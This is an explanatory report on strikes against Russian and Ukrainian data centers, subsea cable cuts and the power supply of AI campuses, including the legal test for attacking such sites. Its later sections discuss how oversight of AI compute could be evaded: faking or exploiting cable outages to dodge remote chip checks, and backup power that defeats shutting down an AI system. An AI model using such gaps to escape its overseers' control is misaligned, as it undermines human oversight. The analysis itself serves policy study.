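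Yandex restored most of its services long before it could replace the hardware, which the newspaper Kommersant expected to take about six months. On November 10 Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud and could not recover the rest. The lost data could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Only customers without backups on Yandex's platform lost data. On December 2 the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that Yandex had restored 99.99 percent of access to files on Disk, its consumer storage service. The company had withdrawn its annual revenue forecast in late October.

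### What happened to Russian AI

Several news reports presented the strikes as an attack on Russian AI. Euronews did so in its headline, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). A Reuters report, published by KSL as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, describes a series of attacks "appearing to target" Russia's hopes of matching the United States and China. Zelensky, however, said the strikes were retaliation.

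The word "ambitions" does not describe the known damage well. Balakovo was not due to receive Russia's largest supercomputer until 2027, and Sberbank, the bank that owns the site and develops the GigaChat model, said its systems were working normally. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were in the data centers that Ukraine hit. As of mid-October the company had not said whether they were damaged, but by October 26 it had moved them to a new location. The move suggests that much of the equipment survived, since Yandex would have little reason to move wreckage, but it does not show how many chips still worked.

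Even a total loss would have been tiny by the standards of frontier AI. When Yandex presented the three machines in 2021, it said they contained 1,592, 1,088 and 1,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or 3,776 altogether. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of an H100's speed, so the three machines equal about 1,200 H100s. Colossus 2 in Memphis has more than a thousand times as much capacity. If training used 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, a common assumption, the three together would deliver:

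3,776 × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yandex's machines would have needed about 16 months to do that much computation. Yandex may own other AI chips, but it would need a great many of them to shorten that time substantially.

The loss could still be serious for Russia. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that the difficulty of buying modern AI chips was the biggest reason Russia lagged. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet expert, told Reuters that buyers have to find sellers who do not fear sanctions, and that the equipment then arrives at high cost through indirect routes. Sberbank has been negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, but it considers Nvidia's CUDA software, on which most AI programs depend, an even bigger obstacle. An American company, by contrast,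 could rent the equivalent of 1,200 H100s commercially. The strikes would do lasting harm to Russian AI mainly because export controls had already made the chips hard to replace.

Estimates differ on how far Russia lagged in AI before October. Sberbank puts the lag of Russian models at up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Russia's lag in the field at as much as three to five years. Sberbank has a commercial interest in a low estimate, and the difference in hardware makes the longer one more believable for anything Russian companies train from scratch. But they can also download and adapt Chinese models, which takes few chips, and strikes on Russian training clusters would not prevent this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the attacks are likely to set Russian AI back further and have minimal effect on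 the global race.

Disruption to AI services already in use is better documented. Temporary outages stopped Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, from answering some users and also affected Sberbank's AI assistant.

### Retaliation without restraint

Russia was the side that made data centers a regular target in September, although it was the more vulnerable of the two. It had concentrated its data at home, while Ukraine had moved its most critical systems out of range. This is evidence against the idea that mutual vulnerability makes states cautious.

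Russian commanders may have overestimated their air defenses or underestimated how much depended on Yandex. They may also have assumed that Ukraine would hit whatever it could reach, even if Russia spared Ukrainian data centers. Ukraine's conduct that summer gave them some reason for that assumption. On June 25, Zelensky announced a 40-day operation against Russia "to press for an end to the war," and the strikes that followed went beyond strictly military targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way*. On July 18, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight employees. The Kyiv Independent's *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?* (2026) gave symmetry as the first reason for the attack, since Russia had repeatedly bombed the Ukrainian delivery company Nova Poshta.

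Retaliation explains Ukraine's choice of target and timing better than it explains the whole campaign. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as a new phase of an existing effort to undermine Russia's economy through its largest businesses. Retaliation was also a convenient justification for both governments, since each could point to an earlier attack by the other.

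Ukraine kept some leverage after October 11, because three of Yandex's large data centers were still untouched and the company had run out of spare capacity. There is no sign that Moscow conceded anything to keep them safe. On December 2, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova ruled out any truce with Ukraine, according to a Vedomosti headline. It is harder to know whether the strikes made Russia more selective about Ukrainian data centers, since governments do not announce which targets they spare. Both countries turned to defense instead. Russia's digital ministry began talks with the military about protecting the sites, and a decree President Vladimir Putin issued in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

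The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that states will now treat data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets, and will attack them even in conflicts short of war. The first prediction looks sound for wars already under way, since Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers within eight months. The second goes further than the evidence, because Russia and Ukraine were at war with each other, and Iran was at war with an ally of the country whose data centers it attacked.

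That difference also limits what the case shows about whether threats of sabotage could prevent an AI race. Russia and Ukraine had been bombing each other's power stations and refineries for years, so striking data centers too added little risk of escalation. The United States or China would risk starting a war by bombing the other's data centers. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had a frontier AI project for the other to fear, and neither government said it was trying to stop one. The war does show that a nuclear power may refrain from using nuclear weapons after an attack on its main AI developers, at least when it is already fighting the attacker and the damage to its AI is modest.

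### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict has no special rule for data centers. The general test comes from Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977 that binds both Russia and Ukraine. An object is a military objective, and so open to attack, only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
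- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

"Nature" covers objects that are military by design, such as tanks. "Purpose" means intended future use. Most commercial data centers could qualify only through purpose or use, for example if an army stores targeting data there. Lawyers call an object that serves both soldiers and civilians "dual-use," but this isn't a separate legal category. If such an object meets both conditions, it is a military objective, and the attacker must take its civilian use into account under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

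When military and civilian customers share a cloud, it is hard to decide what counts as the object of an attack. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, argues that an attacker should assess three parts of a data center as separate objects: the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. On this view, a rack that runs an army's software can be a military objective even if the rack beside it, which runs a hospital's software, is not. But cloud software moves customers' work between servers, so an attacker outside the company is unlikely to know which racks are military objectives, and a drone could not hit only those racks anyway.

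Backup systems also make it doubtful that the second condition is met. If an army's work can move to another site within minutes, destroying one building gains the attacker very little. Datagroup's services kept running after the attack on its Kyiv data center, so even if the company handled Ukrainian intelligence data, the strike probably did not interrupt that work. But an attack's legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and a commander who did not know about the backups might have expected a larger gain.

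The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property count as harm, but on the traditional view inconvenience does not. An attacker could therefore disregard millions of missed taxi rides, but would have to count foreseeable harm to a person with diabetes whose glucose monitor stops working. Lawyers disagree on whether data is legally an "object", and therefore on whether the permanent loss of civilian files counts. Destroyed servers belonging to civilian customers certainly count, unless the attacker can treat the whole building as one military objective, which is also disputed.

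Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, but the Ukrainian data centers were in city office buildings, where a strike was far more likely to kill people. Defenders' duties include keeping military objectives away from densely populated areas where possible. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians during a war.

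*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions that the attacks raise. The two governments' explanations have different weaknesses. Russia at least gave a military reason, and a data center that carries an army's intelligence would probably meet the first condition. But the ministry gave the same reason for strikes on several companies. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* reports Schmitt's position that an attacker must assess each target individually, so military use of a Kyivstar site would not be evidence of military use at Cosmonova's. Schmitt also does not count economic or psychological gains as a military advantage, so if the Institute for the Study of War is right about Russia's economic motive, that motive could not justify the strikes.

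Ukraine's public justification, retaliation, is a weaker legal argument. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers cannot make Yandex's data centers lawful targets. Ukraine would have to show that each site contributed to Russian military action. It is plausible that the military makes some use of such a large company, but DIESL found that only about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector domains it sampled depended directly on Yandex, and it concluded that the state's critical systems were mostly elsewhere. Zelensky also cited a fall in Russian bot activity on social media. Others soon disputed this claim, and on Schmitt's view such a fall would hardly count as a military advantage even if the claim were true.

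Ukraine could instead argue that Yandex helps to pay for the war. The United States accepts attacks on some "war-sustaining" industries, chiefly oil exports that finance an enemy's forces, but most other governments and jurists do not. A company that runs taxis and email would be hard to classify as war-sustaining even under the American view. But Zelensky held back details, and Ukraine may know of military uses it has not made public. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* warns that outside commentators seldom have all the information an attacker had, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions about either side.

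The same issues would be harder to settle for a cluster that trains AI models. If an army were about to use the finished model to select targets, the cluster could qualify as a military objective because of its purpose. But destroying a cluster that is training a general-purpose chatbot offers no definite military advantage now, even if the chatbot might be useful to an army years later. A state that bombed a rival's training run out of fear of what the model might become would therefore have trouble justifying the attack under these rules. Outside an existing war, it would first have to justify using force at all, which the United Nations Charter forbids except in self-defense or with Security Council approval.

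The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the Geneva Conventions, has concentrated on services shared by civilians and armies. ICRC's *Life or Death* (2026), an animated video released in May, explains how people become more vulnerable when both use the same technology company. ICRC's *The Concept of Military Objective under International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a report published in December, covers the legal definition of a military target. In 2023, a board of experts convened by the ICRC recommended that states separate military from civilian digital infrastructure as far as feasible. Separation would better protect civilians and make it easier for attackers to obey the law. Armed forces have reasons to resist separation, because they would have to pay for their own data centers and an enemy could attack those with few legal doubts.

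## Damage to subsea cables in the Red Sea, the Baltic and around Taiwan

Cutting a subsea cable disconnects a data center from its users but leaves the equipment running, whereas drones and missiles destroy it. The attacker can also deny responsibility much more easily, because fishing boats and cargo ships accidentally damage cables every few days.

### Routes, landing stations and repair ships

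TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, tracks more than 600 active and planned subsea cables totaling about 1.5 million kilometers. A UN agency cited in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) says subsea cables carry around 99 percent of global internet traffic. That can only be true of traffic between countries, since much of what people read and watch online comes from servers in their own country.

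Cable owners prefer short routes through waters they know, so cables bunch together in straits. TeleGeography estimates that more than 90 percent of the data capacity between Europe and Asia runs under the Red Sea, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article of October 13. These cables enter the sea through Bab al-Mandeb, a strait about 26 kilometers wide at its narrowest. The article's figure for the strait's share of global internet traffic, nearly one-fifth, is probably much too high. Alan Mauldin, TeleGeography's research director, told Reuters that Red Sea routes account for about 3 percent of international demand and around 10 percent of traffic between regions. His figures fit the 90 percent estimate if Europe and Asia exchange only about a tenth of all traffic between regions. Most of the rest presumably crosses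 the Atlantic or the Pacific.

Each cable ends at a landing station on shore, which powers it and connects it to networks on land. Several cables often share a station or a stretch of beach. Most of the Red Sea cables also cross Egypt by land to reach the Mediterranean, and one accident along that crossing could also affect several of them.

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts between 150 and 200 subsea cable faults a year. At the higher figure, a 15,000-kilometer cable would average about two faults a year. Fishing gear and anchors cause 70 to 80 percent of all faults, mostly in shallow water. Earthquakes, underwater landslides and worn-out equipment cause many of the others.

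To find a break, engineers send a pulse of light along the fiber and time its reflection. A ship then hooks the broken ends, lifts them, and splices in a new piece. The repair takes days, but the ship may first have to finish another job, load spare cable and wait for permits. In 2024 The Verge counted only 22 ships in the world assigned to repairs. Repair times therefore vary widely. A cable between Finland and Germany was working again ten days after it broke in November 2024, but the first of three cables cut in the Red Sea in February 2024 took about five months.

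Operators keep enough spare capacity to cover a single fault, so users seldom notice one unless their country has few cables. Tonga lost its only international cable to a volcanic eruption in 2022. In 2024 a landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables at once and disrupted internet service in more than a dozen African states, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Hidden Leverage of Digital Chokepoints*. Microsoft's cloud in South Africa slowed after the landslide partly because the Red Sea cables that would normally have carried some of the traffic were still broken.

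### The Red Sea cuts of September 2025

On September 6, 2025, several cables failed near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The cable protection committee later listed four: SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE, FALCON and Europe India Gateway. Internet service slowed in at least ten countries, including India, Pakistan and the UAE.

Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud to expect longer delays on traffic through the Middle East. It redirected this traffic over other routes, and by that evening it no longer detected a problem. Azure's data centers kept working, and traffic that did not pass through the region was unaffected. Smaller internet providers had more difficulty because many rent capacity on only one or two cables and have to buy more at short notice when one fails.

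Many people suspected the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea since late 2023. But the committee told the Associated Press that a commercial ship had probably dragged its anchor across the cables. It did not name a ship, so this explanation remains unproven.

The cuts of February 2024 show how an attack can damage cables without targeting them. A Houthi missile hit the cargo ship *Rubymar*, and the crew anchored and abandoned it. The ship then drifted for about two weeks, and its dragging anchor probably cut the three cables. Repairs took so long largely because of the fighting and because Yemen's rival authorities disputed who could issue permits.

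### The Baltic cases and the Finnish courts

The best-documented cases are from the Gulf of Finland, where authorities reached two ships quickly enough to question their crews. On December 25, 2024, the oil tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor there, damaging four data cables and Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The tanker belonged to what Western governments call Russia's shadow fleet, up to 1,000 aging, obscurely owned ships that export Russian oil despite sanctions.

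After the first cable failed, Finnish authorities called the tanker, and the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The tanker then sailed on for about 90 kilometers and cut the other four cables, according to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026). Armed units boarded it by helicopter without resistance. Finnish internet traffic moved to other cables with little effect on users. Electricity was harder to replace, and the Estlink 2 power cable was out of service for about six months. The cable's owners are claiming about €105 million from three of the ship's officers, nearly half of it for lost income.

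The officers' trial stalled over which country had jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the country where the ship is registered or the accused person's home country may prosecute over a collision or other "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court decided that the anchor-dragging was such an incident and dismissed the case. Only the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or Georgia and India, where the officers came from, could then prosecute. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, objected that ships registered in a country that doesn't care could now break cables without consequences.

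The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision on August 27, 2026. It accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident at first, but held that the crew's actions after the authorities called were not accidental. The court also agreed with the lower court that the offense counted as committed in Finland because its effects appeared there (EJIL: Talk!, *Has the Eagle Landed?*, 2026). The case went back to the district court for trial. The three officers had already left Finland, so the country may be unable to try them even though it now has jurisdiction. No court has yet decided whether they meant to damage anything.

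In a second case, on December 31, 2025, the cargo ship *Fitburg*, sailing from St. Petersburg to Israel, dragged its anchor chain and part of an anchor along the seabed for about 130 kilometers. The chain and anchor passed over nine cables and a gas pipeline but damaged only two data cables, which belonged to the telecommunications companies Elisa and Arelion. Elisa rerouted its traffic, and its services continued.

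On November 5, 2026, the Helsinki District Court convicted the captain and the boatswain of the *Fitburg* of aggravated sabotage. The captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. They must also pay about €1.9 million in damages (Perälä, 2026, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*).

Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the Fitburg's anchor was up when the ship left port and that the anchor's locking mechanism worked. A drag mark on the seabed led back to the edge of Russian waters, so the court concluded that somebody had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain had helped lower it. But the court held that both must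 have known it was down, and that the boatswain helped keep the ship going for about two hours after the first Finnish call. It found that the purpose was to harm Finnish society as much as possible and that only chance had limited the damage.

Both men deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's right to try them, according to The Straits Times' *Finland court convicts Fitburg captain and crew member over Baltic sea cable* (2026). They can still appeal (The Insider, *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables*, 2026). The court's finding about knowledge looks stronger than its finding about purpose, for which the public account gives much less evidence. The court's public statement also doesn't establish that the Russian state was involved (Савенко, *Приговор по делу Fitburg показал, почему каждый обрыв кабеля в Балтике вызывает*, 2026). A captain's nationality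 or a ship's last port can't identify who gave an order, if anyone did.

In another Baltic case, Sweden seized the cargo ship *Vezhen* in January 2025 after a cable to Latvia broke. Prosecutors established that the ship's anchor had broken the cable, but they blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship, and released the ship.

### The cuts around Taiwan

Chinese ships have damaged cables to Taiwan's outlying islands several times. In February 2023, both cables to the Matsu Islands broke within a week, and officials blamed a Chinese fishing boat and a Chinese cargo ship. Some 14,000 residents relied for about 50 days on a radio link that carried a fraction of the usual traffic. The Cipher Brief reports that China described such cuts as accidental, while Taipei saw them as deliberate pressure. In 2023, however, Taiwan's government did not accuse Beijing and had no direct evidence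 that the damage was intentional.

Taiwan's first conviction for damaging a subsea cable followed a cut in 2025. Its coast guard had been watching the *Hong Tai 58*, a Togo-registered cargo ship with a Chinese crew, near a cable that links Taiwan to the Penghu Islands. The cable failed early on February 25, and the coast guard detained the ship. Chunghwa Telecom, which owns the cable, moved the traffic to other cables, so customers kept their service.

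In June 2025 a court in Tainan sentenced the captain, surnamed Wang, to three years in prison for deliberately damaging the cable. The court found that Wang had told the crew to lower the anchor in an area marked on the ship's charts as a no-anchoring zone, and that the ship had then drifted back and forth over the cable. Wang admitted carelessness but denied intent. Prosecutors did not charge the other seven crew members or show that anyone in China had ordered the damage. Beijing called the event an ordinary maritime accident.

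Some suspicious cable breaks near Taiwan are not caused by ships. A month before the *Hong Tai 58* case, both Matsu cables failed again within days of each other, and Taiwan's digital ministry attributed the failures to natural wear.

Taiwan's main island has about 14 international cables, so losing one or two does little harm. During a blockade, China could try to cut them all. If it succeeded, satellites could replace only a small part of the lost capacity. Taiwanese users would lose access to most foreign AI services, although the models would keep running in the United States.

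### Iran's threats against cables in the Gulf

In October 2026 Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened data centers and cables in the Gulf, and other Iranian officials soon made the threat more specific. On October 21 Yadollah Javani of the Revolutionary Guards said Iran could hit seven major cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz if anyone attacked Iranian infrastructure. Two unnamed Iranian security officials then told Reuters that detailed plans existed, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. A propaganda video depicting attacks on the cables appeared at about the same time, according to CircleID's *Iran Escalates Threats Against Gulf Undersea Internet Cables*.

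The fighting earlier in 2026 does not seem to have damaged any Gulf cables. The Straits Times mentions the strikes on Amazon's sites but no cable damage. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a research center in Washington, believes Iran wants Gulf governments and American executives to worry about their investments and press President Trump to avoid another war.

The threat is more credible than many others. The strait is shallow and close to Iran's coast, and insurers and repair crews would hesitate to risk a ship there during a war. Iran would also lose less than its neighbors, since it has land connections to other countries and has often shut off its own population's internet.

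Damage to the cables in the Strait of Hormuz would have little global effect, because Mauldin estimates that less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the strait. The effect on Gulf countries would depend on their coastlines. The UAE and Oman have coasts outside the strait, and Saudi Arabia has one on the Red Sea. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have no such alternative, so they would have to send their traffic over land through their neighbors. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on land and sea connections in the Middle East by 2030, which should gradually weaken Iran's leverage.

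The Red Sea would be a more valuable target, and the Houthis captured more of Yemen's coast in September 2026. Iran has not publicly said it plans to attack Red Sea cables. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, takes Rezaei's warning seriously but says Iran's ability to cause serious disruption is not the same as an ability to systematically destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure.

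Attacking cables and data centers together would do more harm than attacking either alone. After the March strikes, Amazon customers who had no distant backups could copy their data out of the Gulf only because the cables still worked.

### What a cut would do to AI

A training run on one campus hardly needs an ocean cable. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, but over links within the site. The training data has to arrive only once, and for text it is surprisingly small. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which take up roughly 60 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would deliver that in:

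60 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes

Video datasets are far larger, but a developer can still copy them before training begins. The training run could then finish even if every cable to the country failed.

Users abroad depend on cables all the time, although a single cut may affect them little. At the speed of light in fiber, a longer route adds this much to each exchange:

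extra delay = 2 × extra distance ÷ 200 km per millisecond

A detour of 10,000 kilometers adds 100 milliseconds to each request. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice, but an AI agent that sends 600 requests one after another would take a minute longer. Congestion on the remaining cables is a bigger problem. If all of a country's cables fail, only models that run inside the country stay available, which gives governments a reason to want some AI chips at home.

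Cable damage can also disrupt companies that move their data between continents or rent chips overseas. A Chinese developer that uses a data center in Malaysia, for example, has to send its programs and data there and get the results back.

Training a model across continents depends most directly on cables. If groups of chips on two continents trained a two-terabyte model (a trillion weights) and exchanged a correction to every weight after each ten-second training step, they would need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. That would be expensive, but it is less than 1 percent of what the newest Atlantic cables can carry. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, the groups work separately and exchange corrections only about every 500 steps, which lowers the average to around three gigabits per second. A break would stop the exchange, but each group could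 keep training by itself and combine results after the repair, probably with some loss of efficiency. Training spread over several sites could also weaken a treaty that counts only large clusters.

### Why uncertain responsibility is dangerous

The number of cable faults has long been steady while the network has grown, so it gives little sign of a worldwide sabotage campaign. Martin reported in August 2026 that officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas were increasingly confident that the breaks there were accidental and that the Kremlin had not directed them. Accidents involving a large fleet of old, badly run tankers would explain many broken cables.

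The statistics cannot rule out a few deliberate cuts, however. Repair crews can tell that an anchor broke a cable, but not why the anchor was down. The *Fitburg* verdict, which came after the officials gave their view, is the strongest evidence against that view so far, but it concerns only one ship. There is also evidence of military preparation. In September, Western officials said that NATO allies had disrupted a secret Russian training exercise for disabling undersea data cables, according to Euronews' *NATO allies successfully foil Russian undersea cable sabotage mission* (2026). The headline calls it a sabotage mission, but training for an attack does not prove that Russia intends to carry one out in peacetime.

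Because accidents are so common, even very suspicious behavior may have an innocent explanation. Suppose that one anchor cut in 50 is deliberate, that every saboteur lies to the coast guard, and that 5 percent of careless crews lie too because they fear the repair bill. The chance that a lying crew is guilty of sabotage is then:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29 percent

In this illustrative case, a government that retaliated against every ship whose crew lied would be wrong about 70% of the time. This helps explain why the Finnish investigators needed the drag mark and the working anchor lock as well as the crew's conduct.

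A state that wants to damage cables can take advantage of this doubt. If its victim could prove responsibility only one time in ten, a $100 million penalty would deter it about as much as a certain penalty of $10 million. The Cipher Brief argues that the ambiguity also helps the attacker by slowing down allies who have to agree on a response. But an attacker that stays hidden cannot easily demand anything. Iran wants the United States and Israel not to attack it again, so it has made its threat openly.

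Mistaking an accident for an attack could be worse than the reverse. If several cables near Taiwan broke during a military crisis, commanders might think an attack had begun and act before anyone had examined the seabed. A government might also see repairs as a threat if it thought the repair ship was gathering intelligence.

Prosecuting crews allows a government to respond without accusing another state. The government needs proof against two or three people, and a court can take months to weigh the evidence. Quick detection can also limit the damage. In both Finnish cases the ships kept dragging their anchors until the authorities intervened, and the appeals court noted that the intervention had saved other cables from the *Eagle S*. But boarding ships is risky. In May 2025 a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace while Estonia was trying to inspect a tanker bound for a Russian port.

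### Whether cables help oversight

An inspector can learn little from subsea cables about who is training a frontier model. Cable routes are public, and a government with authority over a landing station can measure how much data passes through it. But encryption hides the content, and a large training run may send less data across the ocean than a video service does. Heavy traffic from a data center is better evidence that it serves many users abroad than that it is training a model.

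Cutting a cable is also a poor way to stop a model. The model would keep running for domestic users, and any copies in other countries would keep running. Everyone else who relied on the cable, including hospitals and banks, would lose service too. A government that wants to stop a particular foreign customer from using American chips can order the cloud company to close the account, and can reverse that order the same day.

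Oversight may depend on working cables. After a break, a chip that had never left Malaysia could fail a remote location check because its response took a longer route, and if the connection failed completely, inspectors would receive no response. An agreement that relied on such checks would need rules for how long a site could be out of contact before inspectors visited. Otherwise the owner of a hidden project could blame lost contact on an accidental cable fault or cause a fault deliberately.

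## Electricity supply and the ability to switch a data center off

A data center can keep computing without a network connection but not without electricity, so cutting the power is the most direct way to stop an AI system from outside. Most owners make this harder by designing their sites to keep running when the grid fails.

### From the transmission line to the chip

A large AI campus usually has its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming transmission lines. Smaller transformers beside each building lower it again, and equipment in the server racks converts it to the roughly one volt that chips use. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in late 2026, can draw about 1.6 gigawatts, as much as one and a half ordinary nuclear reactors produce. This estimate assumes that its cooling and other overheads are typical of the sites Epoch AI tracks.

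An uninterruptible power supply sits between the grid and the servers and takes over as soon as the voltage drops. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the American and Canadian grids, describes the common designs in its incident review *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites use battery banks that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, and others put a small battery in every rack. A few use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts. The batteries hold only minutes of power because they just have to last until the backup generators are running. The generators' tanks typically hold enough fuel for a day or two, and trucks can refill them.

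AI developers don't always pay for this protection. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta relies on a dependable grid connection instead of on-site generators and battery backup for its AI chips. A training run loses only the work since its last save, so an occasional outage costs less than the equipment would. A utility could stop such a site almost instantly. Other developers have built their own power plants because the grid could not supply them soon enough. Colossus 2 gets much of its electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and the Stargate site in Abilene has a gas plant of about 360 megawatts.

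### Years of waiting for equipment

The turbines and transformers that supply this power are scarce. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. In December 2025 GE Vernova expected to end the year with orders and reservations for 80 gigawatts of gas turbines, stretching into 2029. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in mid-2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid.

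A grid connection can take even longer. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, told developers in 2024 that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, proposed in November 2026 to study requests from large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A faster study would not shorten the construction that follows. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030 (PJM, 2026).

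Electricity is a weaker chokepoint than chipmaking, because a developer that can't get a large turbine can buy smaller ones, gas engines or fuel cells at a higher price. Shortages of power equipment delay new data centers and push them toward places with spare power, but don't let any one company or country block them. The shortages matter more after an accident, because a campus that lost its main transformers and had no spares could stand idle for two years even if its chips were undamaged.

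### How data centers left the Virginia grid

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia, home to the world's densest cluster of data centers. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it. This caused six voltage dips in the surrounding area within 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and reduced the voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

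Data centers accounting for about 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid. NERC talked to the owners and found that the data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power, and that no utility equipment had disconnected them. Many used a control that counts voltage dips and typically switches the site to backup after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

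A sudden loss of demand can endanger a grid as much as a sudden loss of supply, because the two have to match from second to second. When demand drops suddenly, generators speed up and the voltage rises, which can damage equipment or make more of it disconnect. Operators had long planned for suddenly losing a power plant, but not for losing this much demand. In the 2024 incident, the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off equipment that raises it.

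An incident on July 22, 2026, was more than twice as large. PJM reports that 2,970 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid after another line failed in Northern Virginia, and that the resulting rise in voltage caused a second group of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or 3.8 percent, and operators restored the balance within nine minutes. The second loss is more worrying than the first because it shows that one group of data centers disconnecting can cause another to do the same.

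In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames uniform design. Savalia argues that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices reacted to the same dip in the same way, even though no single setting was wrong. Savalia proposes coordinating the devices' settings with the utilities' equipment and removing controls that keep a campus off the grid for hours. That would cost data center owners money, and some existing equipment could not be adjusted.

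These events also show why a power cut may not stop an AI system. To grid operators, gigawatts of data centers seemed to have switched off, but the servers were still running on batteries and diesel generators.

### What regulators have required since 2024

NERC began by issuing an alert at its highest level on May 4, 2026, after finding that grid companies generally lacked procedures for dealing with data centers. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid. The companies had to report by August 3 on what they had done, but NERC cannot penalize them for not taking the actions.

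Several of these actions would produce information useful for overseeing AI, although NERC's only purpose was to keep the grid stable. Planners should ask each data center whether it is for AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing, and in what proportions. They should also review a site again if its owner converts it to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency to AI training. The answers come from the owners, and NERC's confidentiality rules protect them, so an AI regulator would need separate authority to see them. (Electricity use can also help to reveal a site that nobody has declared.)

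The seventh action, which comes closest to a means of control, is that grid operators should set up channels to data centers and use them to give instructions that prevent emergencies. Such a channel could carry a request to shut down an AI system as easily as a request to save power. If the channel could operate equipment directly, hackers who took it over might be able to disconnect many sites at once and cause the kind of disturbance it was meant to prevent.

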